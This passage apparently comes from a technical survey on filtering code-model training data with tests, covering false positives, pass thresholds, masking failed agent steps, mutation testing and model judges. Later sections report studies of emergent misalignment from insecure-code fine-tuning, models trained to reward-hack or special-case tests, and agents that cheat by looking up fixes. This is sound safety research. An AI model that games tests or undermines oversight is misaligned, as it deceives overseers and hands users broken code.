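The amount of data probably explains only part of the *OpenCodeReasoning* result. The failing set was as small as the passing set, and its LiveCodeBench score was 1.8 points below that of the full data. The mix of problems is a more likely cause of the remaining gap. In the experiments with Command 7B, correct solutions raised scores by about 3 points and a harder mix of problems raised them by about 6. Those results come from another model and other benchmarks, but they show how a filter can improve the solutions and still make the training set worse.

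Filtering also affects the two datasets from Ahmad and colleagues differently. *OpenCodeInstruct* has one solution per problem, so rejecting the solution removes the problem. *OpenCodeReasoning* has many solutions per problem, so a hard problem is more likely to be left with a few while an easy one keeps most. Capping the number of solutions per problem, as in ReST-EM, would have reduced that imbalance.

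A third difference is how much the student model can still learn from a failed solution. Suppose a teacher model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning about the median task. It restates the problem, compares sorting with other methods and works through an example, but it does not handle lists of even length, so the final program has one faulty line of about ten tokens. The training loss is a sum over all the tokens, so nearly everything the student learns from this sample is sound. If the sample consists only of the faulty one-line function, the mistake makes up a large part of what the student learns. This argument does not cover every failure, because a wrong idea early in the reasoning could spoil much more of it.

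Slinko and colleagues argue that a model trained on a stronger model's runs learns better ways to reason and use tools whether or not the runs succeed, and that choosing only successful runs also steers it towards actions that solve the task. In their experiments, a model that resolved 7.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified reached 27.7% after training on failed runs alone, and 30.9% after training on an equal number of successful runs instead. Training on failed runs therefore produced 87% of the improvement that training on successful runs did.

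This helps explain why discarding failed solutions raised pass@1 in DRY-SFT, even though it shrank the training set. A model that trains on its own output has no stronger model to learn from, so its failed solutions contain little besides its own mistakes.

To find out whether a filter is worthwhile, a developer should therefore replace the demonstrations it removes, sampling more solutions to the hard tasks until the filtered and unfiltered training sets have the same number of demonstrations for each task. This is impossible for tasks where the model never produces a passing solution, so the developer has to either train on a failed attempt or leave the task out.

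### Lowering the pass threshold

One response to false negatives is to keep solutions that fail a few tests. Gureja and colleagues trained models on data filtered at pass thresholds from 10% to 100%, again with 70,000 synthetic samples in each run. Thresholds between 60% and 80% gave the best results in most of the four programming languages, and 100% did worse.

Whether a lower threshold helps depends on how good the tests are. Suppose that a suite has ten tests, each of which wrongly rejects a correct solution 10% of the time. A weak test catches a given wrong solution 30% of the time, and a strong one 60%. If the results of the tests are independent, the filter keeps these shares:

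| Tests | Pass threshold | Correct solutions kept | Wrong solutions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 35% | 2.8% |
| Weak | 80% | 93% | 38% |
| Strong | 100% | 35% | 0.01% |
| Strong | 80% | 93% | 1.2% |

In both cases the lower threshold recovers most of the correct solutions. With weak tests it also lets in more than a third of the wrong ones, while strong tests still reject almost all of them. (These rates are invented too.)

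The experiments show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Gureja and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a model for tests. The simplest gave it only the problem description. The second also showed it a solution and some existing tests, and asked for edge cases. The third showed it several solutions and asked for tests that at least one would fail. Lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% reduced the score on LBPP, a benchmark of difficult human-written problems, by half a point with the simplest tests. The score rose with the other two kinds, by a full point in the second case.

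These differences are small, and the paper does not show how much they vary between training runs. A lower threshold also changes the mix of problems by letting in more solutions to hard ones. Some of the benefit may come from that change, as it did when Gureja and colleagues varied the difficulty directly.

A pass threshold is coarse when the test suite is small. With three tests, a threshold of 70% is the same as 100%, because passing two of three is only 67%. A threshold of 60% lets those solutions in. If a developer adds a test on [1, 2, 3, 4] to the original median suite, the faulty function passes two of the three tests and stays in the data at 60%, even though the new test caught its mistake. The share of tests passed doesn't show which test failed, and one failure may matter far more than another.

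### Learning from failed runs

Agent runs allow a more precise response, because a developer can keep a failed run and mask its harmful steps, leaving them out of the loss. Slinko and colleagues call this *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. A second model, the critic, reads the whole run and labels each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. If $a_t$ is the agent's output at step $t$, the student minimises

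$$-\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \text{the task and all earlier steps}),$$

where $w_t$ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other.

They used 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from SWE-smith to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Claude Sonnet 4 was the critic, which cost $660 for 5,000 runs. Each score below is an average over seven evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, except the first, which comes from an earlier paper.

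| Training runs | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Successful and failed | 28.5% |
| Successful only | 30.9% |
| Successful, and failed with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Successful and failed, with harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

Compared with training on everything, dropping the failed runs added 2.4 points and masking their harmful steps added 3.7. The difference between masking and dropping is 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. Some of that difference may be because the masked version had twice as many runs to learn from. In a separate comparison that used the same failed runs in both versions, and no other runs, masking added 1.1 points, so the masking itself seems to help.

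The gain is surprising because the critic was not very accurate. It labelled 7.1% of the steps in failed runs as harmful, whereas people who read 20 failed runs judged up to 24% of the steps to be mistakes. When the critic called a step harmful, the human label matched only 60% of the time. A better critic might increase the gain, or a moderate number of bad steps may do little harm to the student's training.

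Masking steps in the successful runs as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. Masking did improve the score in *SWE-Lego*, but that method chooses steps by their error messages, which are an objective sign that a command went wrong. The critic has to judge whether a step leads towards a solution, and in a successful run a step that looks like a detour may have been necessary. The drop could also be partly chance, since two models trained the same way with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average.

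### What the benchmarks cannot measure

The comparisons above judge trained models by running their code on tests. A wrong solution that passes therefore counts as a success in the evaluation as well as in the filter. Suppose that two models each write 100 solutions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong but passes | Fails | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a weak filter | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70% |
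| Trained with a strict filter | 66 | 4 | 30 | 70% |

The second model writes fewer than half as many false positives, but the benchmark shows no difference and could even rank a worse model first. If stricter filtering led to a third model with 64 correct solutions and 2 false positives, it would score 66% and seem to have gotten worse.

Zhang and colleagues added tests to their audited training set to catch false positives, which are incorrect solutions that pass the existing tests. The new model's score changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between runs. They point out that the benchmarks use their original tests, which accept false positives, so the scores cannot show whether the new model writes fewer of them.

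If filtering taught a model to avoid subtle errors, fewer of its solutions should pass a benchmark's original tests but fail added ones. The *OpenCodeInstruct* scores allow a rough, partial check, since HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus add tests to HumanEval and MBPP. Scores were lower on HumanEval Plus than on HumanEval by 4.7 points for the model trained on passing solutions, 4.7 for the one trained on failing solutions and 5.1 for the one trained on a random selection. From MBPP to MBPP Plus, the drops were 11.0, 10.3 and 10.9 points. Training on solutions that had passed every test made almost no difference to how many errors the extra tests caught.

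## What a model learns from wrong demonstrations that passed

The *OpenCodeInstruct* scores combine all errors, so they can't show whether a model learned a particular mistake from its training data. A wrong demonstration can cause errors beyond a single request, because the training loss treats its code as the right response to the task and so makes the model more likely to write it again.

Suppose a task asks for the average of a list and says that the function should return `None` for an empty list. This solution passes because no test uses an empty list:

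```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The function divides by zero and crashes on an empty list. Fine-tuning on it can teach the model this error. Because the same parameters serve every task, it may also make the model less likely to handle empty lists when a user asks for code that finds the longest word in a list or the highest price.

### Scattered and systematic errors

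The more demonstrations make the same mistake, the stronger the model's habit of repeating it becomes. Some errors are scattered and differ from one demonstration to the next, while systematic errors recur whenever a certain situation comes up. For example, every solution in a dataset might skip the check for empty input or special-case the tested values.

Consider one choice that a solution has to make, such as whether to check for an empty list. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of demonstrations that get it wrong, among tasks that look alike to the model, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gets it wrong. The average loss on this choice is

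$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-q) - \varepsilon \log q,$$

which is smallest when $q = \varepsilon$. A model that fits the data exactly therefore makes the mistake as often as the demonstrations do. At temperature 0, it makes the mistake only if the wrong choice is the most common one.

The table applies this to 10,000 invented demonstrations, one per task, of which 1,000 are wrong.

| Where the errors are | Share wrong among the affected tasks | Model's error rate at temperature 1 | Model's error rate at temperature 0 |
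|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all tasks | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| All in one kind of task, an eighth of the total, and all the same mistake | 80% | 10% | 12.5% |

At temperature 0, the model does better than its training data when the errors are scattered, but worse when they are systematic. In the systematic case, it always makes the mistake on the affected tasks, whereas a fifth of the demonstrations for those tasks were correct.

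In practice, scattered errors still take the place of correct demonstrations, and a model trained on the same data many times may memorise some of the errors.

A filter can also turn scattered errors into systematic ones. Suppose 70 of 100 candidates are correct, 10 crash on empty input, 10 mishandle negative numbers and 10 drop the last item. The tests include negative numbers and ordinary lists, but no empty list. The filter keeps 80 solutions and reduces the share of wrong ones from 30% to 12.5%, but all the wrong ones that remain crash on empty input. If the same model wrote the tests for every task and usually left out empty input, solutions with this error would pass throughout the dataset.

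Some evidence suggests that false positives have features in common. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) compared HumanEval solutions that passed only the standard tests with solutions that also passed more thorough tests. The false positives had worse code quality on every measure and broke a requested naming convention more often. In a sample of ten false positives from two benchmarks, some failed on unusual inputs that the standard tests left out. A model trained on such solutions could learn the untidy style along with the errors.

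The distinction between random and systematic checker errors also matters in reinforcement learning, according to two analyses cited by Zhang and colleagues. If the errors are random, whether the model learns depends on how much more often the checker accepts correct solutions than wrong ones. If they are systematic, rejecting correct solutions mainly delays learning, but accepting wrong ones can stall it or make performance collapse. The danger is probably smaller in a single round of supervised fine-tuning, because the demonstrations are fixed and the model can't shift towards whatever the checker accepts. In a self-training loop, it has some opportunity to shift between rounds.

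### Buggy examples in a prompt

Chen and colleagues tested whether Codex would write worse code than it was able to when its prompt contained buggy code. They used 158 HumanEval problems, and for 30 of these they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a single wrong character or a loop that stops one step early. Each prompt contained three solved problems followed by a new one. The three solutions were correct in one condition and buggy in another.

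One of the buggy examples is supposed to list the planets between two named planets, in order of distance from the Sun. It works for Jupiter and Neptune, but it returns nothing if the first planet is farther from the Sun than the second, as with Earth and Mercury. Like the faulty median function, it would pass a test suite that included only the easier case.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

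Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts were simply unusual enough to confuse the model, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and the bugs they had chosen were common ones.

The experiment tested prompts and left the model's parameters unchanged, so the effect lasted only as long as the prompt. It didn't measure what happens when a developer trains on buggy solutions, but it suggests that a model picks up a level of quality from examples as well as particular techniques. If fine-tuning works in a similar way, wrong demonstrations could lower the quality of a model's code without teaching it any new mistake. As a remedy, Chen and colleagues proposed fine-tuning on bug-free code. Because people find such code hard to write, they suggested filtering existing data to get it.

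### Demonstrations of insecure code

In the best-known experiment on harmful coding demonstrations, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

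How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked after seeing interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear when the demonstrations contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the request presented as educational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the educational framing removed most of the effect, but not all of it. Either way, the same flawed code had very different results depending on whether the user had asked for it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such an answer, as well as the flaw itself.

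OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found support for this explanation in GPT-4o's internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they reproduced the insecure-code result with a stricter grader, then broke that activity down into many features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

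They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens the characters likely to give such answers, which affects the model's behaviour on other subjects too.

The effect was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice worked almost as well on the general questions, but left the model more likely to write insecure code.

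### Replications and objections

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest open model they tested, the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote a threat involving a gun.

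GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models did so in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in one of their two runs. Larger models were more affected, as in the buggy-prompt experiment, though the two experiments measured very different things.

The broad misbehaviour also appeared late in training, after the models had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early to avoid it. A model stopped at that point answers general questions normally but still writes code with security flaws, because that was the task it was trained on. For a developer who filters demonstrations, the insecure code is probably the more important result, because the models learned this narrow error first and more reliably than the broad misbehaviour.

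Later training on good data may hide misalignment instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code and then on up to 43,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model misbehaved less on the standard questions as the number of these examples increased, but misalignment persisted under a system prompt about coding, even after the full set. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. A developer who checks a code model only with general questions could therefore miss misbehaviour that appears when people use it for programming.

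The measurements are also open to dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the results depend on which model judges the answers and what threshold the researchers set. A model that has just become less capable can also look misaligned. Wang and colleagues saw mildly incoherent and misaligned answers from GPT-4o after only 5 to 10 training steps on harmless text written by people. This is a good reason to compare against a model fine-tuned on secure code, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, and not only against the original model.

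### Demonstrations that game their tests

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on demonstrations that satisfy a check without doing what the user wanted. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this also produced emergent misalignment, although the demonstrations contained nothing harmful. The effect was stronger in larger models, and weak or absent in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B.

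Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a narrower effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. Its score on their main misalignment test stayed at 0%, but it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. The feature associated with questionable characters also became more active. Training a model to cheat may therefore make it dishonest in related ways without making it openly malicious.

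These experiments used demonstrations or rewards that favoured cheating. But a 2025 LessWrong post, *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, describes how a model can also learn to special-case tests by training on solutions that don't. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. A correct solution could not pass all the tests, so an execution filter that required passing every test would have kept only solutions that satisfied the wrong one.

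They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its code, and it special-cased 28% of the time. They then sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only those that didn't special-case, using another model as the judge. By reading the results themselves, they caught two or three bad solutions that the judge had missed. This left 146 demonstrations, each containing the model's written reasoning and a program with no special-casing.

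Fine-tuning reduced special-casing on new problems of the same kind when the training data kept the original instruction, which encouraged special-casing. Without that instruction, fine-tuning raised special-casing above the model's original rate, by nearly as much as ordinary training on examples that all special-cased. As one reader objected, the comparison with ordinary training isn't entirely fair, because that training kept the instruction and so taught the model to special-case when told to.

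The researchers attribute the increase to the reasoning. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning included the idea of working around the test, followed by a decision to write the correct function. The workaround idea did not appear in the final program, but the training loss covered the reasoning too.

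Training other models on the same demonstrations increased special-casing in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both started with high rates. Every model still special-cased more often than it did after training with the original instruction in place. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on hidden similarities between GPT-4o-mini and its own output.

The post doesn't include an obvious next step, training on the programs without the reasoning. The dataset was also small, and the researchers confirmed the effect only on these problems and a multiple-choice version of them. They don't think the mechanism explains why leading models game tests today.

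Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in any filter that checks only the final program. When demonstrations include the teacher model's reasoning, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2, the teacher can reason about satisfying the tests and then write a correct program, and the student learns to imitate both the reasoning and the program.

### Accidental errors mixed with good code

In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately wrote or selected bad data. The errors that pass an execution filter are accidental and mixed with correct solutions to similar tasks, so it matters how many bad demonstrations it takes to change a model.

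Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in a dataset of 6,000. For code, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the answers were insecure, while for health advice 25% bad answers was enough. In the SWE-Gym audit, about a quarter of the passing patches were false positives, far below the 75% for code. However, the internal feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

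A false positive can be hard to tell apart from the demonstrations that Betley and colleagues used. If a program works but has a security flaw, the demonstration contains an ordinary request, insecure code and no warning, as theirs did. In one group of tasks from the CWEval experiment, 80% of the working Python samples were insecure, so a dataset made up entirely of such tasks would exceed the 75% share. Most datasets cover a much wider range of tasks, so broad misbehaviour seems unlikely, but the model could still learn to use an unsafe loader whenever a task needs one.

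The closest study of wrong data in varying amounts is *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* by Ouyang, T and Jin (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, with 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the examples correct. Coding performance rose gradually with the share of correct data, and incorrect code had no effect on the model's moral alignment.

It is hard to draw a threshold from this study. Ouyang and colleagues report in the abstract that 10 to 25% incorrect data dramatically reduces performance, but in the results section they call the effect of the same amount insignificant. Their comparison point for 100% correct data was GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so the effect of wrong answers is mixed with the effect of fine-tuning itself. A language model judged the results. They also used code that experts had labelled obviously incorrect, whereas false positives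 are usually subtler because they have to pass the tests.

A search found no studies that vary the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests in fine-tuning data. Such a study would keep the tasks and the number of demonstrations fixed, replace some correct solutions with wrong ones that pass, and check the trained model with stricter tests. It would also need to compare scattered errors with the same number of errors of one kind. Experiments have found that failing solutions can still make good training data, but they mostly measured overall scores rather than whether particular mistakes became more common, so they do not settle what a model learns from wrong solutions that pass.

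The nearest evidence on accidental errors comes from reinforcement learning runs by Zhang and colleagues. They had added tests to 143 tasks to catch false positives, and they used these tests to regrade patches from models trained without them. About 19% of the patches that passed the original tests failed the added ones. This share stayed roughly the same throughout training, so rewarding wrong patches had not made them noticeably more common.

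Including the extra tests in training also made little difference. In the two pairs of runs that Zhang and colleagues could compare, models trained with the extra tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often. The runs lasted only 80 steps, and the added tests caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches. The patches also came from the model being trained, so they contained mistakes it already made, whereas a teacher model's false positives could introduce new ones.

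## Ways to strengthen the filter

If solutions must pass every test, adding a test can only remove solutions from the training data. The new test may remove correct solutions as well as false positives, so a developer needs to know how many of each it removes.

If a new test passes a share *u* of the correct solutions that survived the old tests and a share *v* of the wrong ones, it multiplies the odds that a surviving solution is correct by *u*/*v*. For example, a correct test on [1, 2, 3, 4] keeps every correct median function and removes the one that mishandles even-length lists. If the test's expected answer is wrongly set to 3, it removes every correct function and keeps the faulty one, so all the survivors are false positives. An over-specific test, such as one that requires `None` for an empty list, does less damage, but it still rejects some good solutions without catching the even-length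 mistake.

### Tests that separate the candidates

Test inputs are more useful when the candidates for a task disagree on the output. If one median function returns 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and another returns 3, at least one of them is wrong. If all the candidates give the same output on an input, a test on that input keeps or rejects all of them.

Gureja and colleagues showed a model several candidate solutions and asked it for tests that at least one would fail. They compared types of tests using the same amount of training data, and always kept only solutions that passed every test. Filtering with tests aimed at edge cases produced a model that scored 3 points higher on pass@1 than filtering with minimal tests, and using tests that at least one candidate failed added 1 more point. The best model scored 7 points above the base model, so better tests accounted for about 4 of those points.

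The method requires an extra model call per task and another run of every candidate. Its main weakness is that the test's expected output can be wrong. When candidates disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A test with a wrong expected output also meets the request, because a correct candidate will fail it. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* reports that the inputs most likely to expose a bug tend to be edge cases, for which models find the correct output harder to predict. Its remedy is to sample eight predictions and keep the test only if more than half agree, which probably discards some of the most useful tests.

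Having several models write the tests is a less reliable way to strengthen the filter. When Gureja and colleagues used three models instead of one, scores rose by 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, fell by 1 in Python and hardly changed in JavaScript.

### Planting bugs in a correct solution

*Mutation testing* checks a test suite without any candidates. The developer makes a small change to a correct solution, which produces a faulty copy called a *mutant*, and runs the tests on it. If the mutant passes, the suite probably lacks a test. A correct median function might look like this:

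```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m-1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The table shows six mutants and which of them each suite catches. The original suite tests [3, 1, 2] and [5], and the other two each add one list of even length.

| Change to the function | Original suite | With [1, 2, 3, 4] added | With [4, 1, 2, 3] added |
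|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the sort | caught | caught | caught |
| Uses `s[m]` twice in the last line | missed | caught | caught |
| Subtracts instead of adding | missed | caught | caught |
| Rounds the average down | missed | caught | caught |
| Uses `xs` instead of `s` in the last line | missed | missed | caught |
| Sorts in descending order | missed | missed | missed |

The second mutant has the same bug as the faulty function from the first section, and either even-length list catches it. The fifth doesn't use the sorted list, so it passes the test on [1, 2, 3, 4], which is already in order. No test can catch the last one, because the middle of a list is the same from either end. Somebody has to recognise such *equivalent mutants*, since no program can identify them all.

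Mutation testing needs a correct solution and one run of the suite for each mutant, which takes little compute for a short function but a lot for a repository with hundreds of tests. Mutants also resemble slips more than misunderstandings of the task. Ye and colleagues tried code coverage and similar criteria for choosing tests for contest problems and found them ineffective. They argue that traditional methods, including mutation testing, miss subtle differences between complex solutions.

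A language model can plant more realistic bugs. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, a model alters the reference solution and then proposes inputs, and the pipeline keeps the inputs for which the two versions give different outputs. Fine-tuning models on these examples increased the share of tests that both exposed a bug and had the correct expected output by up to 7.6 percentage points over prompting alone.

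### Random inputs with trusted answers

A developer with a reference solution can also compare each candidate with it on random inputs:

```python
for _ in range(1000):
    size = random.randint(1, 8)
    xs = [random.randint(0, 9) for _ in range(size)]
    assert median(xs) == statistics.median(xs)
```

The faulty median function fails on about 39% of these lists, so ten of them expose its even-length bug more than 99% of the time, even if nobody suspected the bug in advance.

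The inputs must still follow the task's rules. If `size` could be 0, the library function would raise an error that isn't part of the task. Ye and colleagues therefore have a model write a validator for each problem, a function that checks every generated input against the limits in the problem statement.

The reference program can also be wrong. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that test generation succeeded for 81.9% of 32,500 contest problems. For 6.6%, every available reference program was faulty. For another 5.9%, a check for agreement between outputs removed every output.

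*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* uses agreement between human solutions to check generated tests. For each problem, a model writes ten programs that each generate a batch of 15 inputs. Up to ten human solutions that passed the original tests then run on every batch. The pipeline keeps a batch only if at least two solutions give identical outputs on all 15 inputs. A mistake in one solution is therefore not enough to create a bad test, though two solutions with the same bug could still agree.

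On a sample of 257 problems, the generated tests reduced the average share of known wrong solutions that passed from 8.3% to 2.1%. The share fell on 120 problems and stayed the same on the rest. But on 134 problems the tests also rejected more of the solutions held to be correct. On average, the share of these solutions that passed fell from almost 100% to 90%.

Some of these rejections corrected earlier labelling mistakes. On one problem, the new tests removed 26 false positives and three solutions labelled correct, and a manual check confirmed that those three labels were wrong. On 20 problems, however, the pass rate of solutions labelled correct fell by more than 50 points. A drop this large can also come from invalid inputs, overly slow tests or problems with several valid answers.

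Even if every rejected solution had been correct, a larger share of the survivors would be correct on average. The averages give *u* = 0.90 and *v* = 0.26, so the new tests multiply the odds that a surviving solution is correct by about 3.5. If 20% of a model's candidates were correct, the correct share of survivors would rise from about 75% to 91%. The calculation is rough because the averages hide large differences between problems.

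The pipeline then discards suspicious tests, such as those on which more than 20% of the correct solutions time out or more than 40% crash or give a different answer. It also drops a problem if the remaining tests reject more than a quarter of its correct solutions or accept more than 5% of its wrong ones. But strict rules like these can leave mostly easy problems, whose original tests were already adequate.

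### Scoring tests on known wrong solutions

Developers can measure a test suite directly using the large archives of rejected programs on contest sites. For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem and ran the tests on them. They published the share of correct programs accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected for each of 10,166 problems, so a developer can drop the problems whose tests do badly on either measure.

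A test suite that rejects every program catches all the wrong ones, so it also matters to measure how often a suite accepts correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reports that Wang and colleagues found more than 4,000 problems in the original CodeContests on which the tests rejected nearly all correct submissions. Only 67.1% of the dataset's mutation-generated inputs followed the rules of their problem.

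The result also depends on which wrong programs the archive contains. Catching a program that crashes on every input is little evidence that a suite is good. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) describes a collection of 118,611 wrong human solutions to 500 problems. It grades them by how many tests each program passes before its first failure, so a developer can check whether new tests also catch the programs that fail late.

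Most tasks outside contests have no archive of wrong solutions. Ye and colleagues instead have models of different sizes write wrong solutions in the style of programmers of different skill levels. They choose tests that catch these solutions, and always keep some of the longest and shortest inputs. In reinforcement learning, the stronger tests improved results by 3 to 5% on average across HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. A suite built this way may still miss mistakes that none of the generated solutions contain.

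### A model as judge beside the tests

A model can also read a solution and decide whether it is correct, which requires a model call for each task or solution but no tests or sandbox. Gureja and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each choose one solution per problem from several attempts. The resulting training sets worked about as well as the set chosen with edge-case tests and better than the one chosen with minimal tests.

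Each judge's selection overlapped with the edge-case tests' selection by only about 33%, and the two judges' selections overlapped with each other by 49%. Gureja and colleagues think the judges picked up on qualities that tests miss. That may be true, but low overlap alone doesn't show that a judge catches the tests' mistakes, because two sound methods can choose different solutions when a problem has several good ones.

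A developer who uses both tests and a judge has to decide what to do when they disagree. As an invented example, suppose the tests pass 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the judge approves 90% and 20%, respectively, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to approve then keeps 85.5% of correct solutions and only 2% of wrong ones. If the judge misreads the task the same way the test writer did, it will approve many of the wrong solutions that pass the tests, and the benefit will be much smaller.

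For agent runs, a judge can check how the agent arrived at its answer. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examines runs in which an agent found the original fix, for example by looking up the pull request, instead of working out its own. These runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so a filter based on tests alone would favour them. In reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team combined monitoring for such shortcuts with a check on task quality. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of issues the agent resolved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it resolved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

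### Checking the tasks before training

When the tests are at fault, a developer can repair or remove the whole task. *The Verification Horizon* checks task quality with an agent that explores the repository, reads the issue and the tests, and decides whether the tests match the issue. On human-labelled tasks, the best version of the agent recognised 87% of those with matching tests, but about a quarter of the tasks it approved did not have matching tests. Reinforcement learning on the approved tasks improved an internal Qwen model on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

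The SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues confirms each suspected fault by running code. It cost at least $1.30 per task in model use. The table gives the average share of issues that Qwen3.5-9B resolved after they trained it with reinforcement learning, with three runs on each set of 512 tasks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
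| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with tests added against false positives | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original ones. Replacing only the tasks the model never solved was not an adequate substitute for the audit, because it left in flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved. Only cases in which attempts at the same task get different rewards affect this kind of training, and these flawed tasks accounted for about a fifth of them.

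Adding tests to catch false positives made no detectable difference. Zhang and colleagues built the tests from scripts that had exposed wrong patches. To avoid rejecting good patches, they kept a test only if it passed on the original code, the reference solution and every patch not confirmed as wrong. The remaining 493 tests caught 55% of the false positives they had started from. In the later sample, the tests caught only a quarter of the false positives, and about half of the false positives were on tasks with no new tests.

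This caution can let wrong patches through the filter. In one task, which concerned an issue in Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, five of the seven distinct patches that passed were wrong. Zhang and colleagues built a new test from each of the five, but discarded four of the tests because each also rejected a patch on which the two judging models disagreed. The remaining test caught only one of the five wrong patches.

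In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result from stronger tests. They started with 17,861 tasks from three collections, all of which had passed the usual fail-to-pass check. An agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches from the issue text, and on 5,351 tasks (30%) a wrong patch passed the tests. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests that were too loose, which improved scores on tasks outside the training set in comparisons that changed only the training data.

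The two studies may differ because they covered different numbers of tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the *Arctic-SWE* comparison used 4,889 tasks, all with tests found to be too loose, while their own new tests covered about a quarter of a much smaller set. The new SWE-Gym tests could miss incomplete fixes, as could the audit's count of false positives.

Chance may also matter, because the *Arctic-SWE* comparisons rest on single runs. The SWE-Gym results show how misleading one run can be. Each run with the added tests had a counterpart without them that used the same random seed and task order. On SWE-bench Pro, the added tests lowered the score by 1.8 points in the first pair, barely changed it in the second and raised it by 5.1 points in the third.

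Liu and colleagues also rewrote 1,233 issues to state what the tests required, then selected 7,500 tasks whose issue, tests and reference solution agreed. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on this selection and 62.0% after training on unfiltered tasks from one collection, R2E-Gym. Both trained versions scored 38.3% on the first version of SWE-bench Pro. The two runs used different pools of tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the selection, but a separate, controlled comparison by Liu and colleagues also favoured it.

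The evidence for removing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes is stronger than the evidence for adding tests to catch false positives. Selecting better tasks led to gains in all three studies, one of which included repeated runs. The evidence on false positives is mixed, partly because benchmarks with weak tests can't detect the improvement. These results all come from reinforcement learning, which is probably more sensitive to false negatives than supervised fine-tuning is.

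### Human review and records

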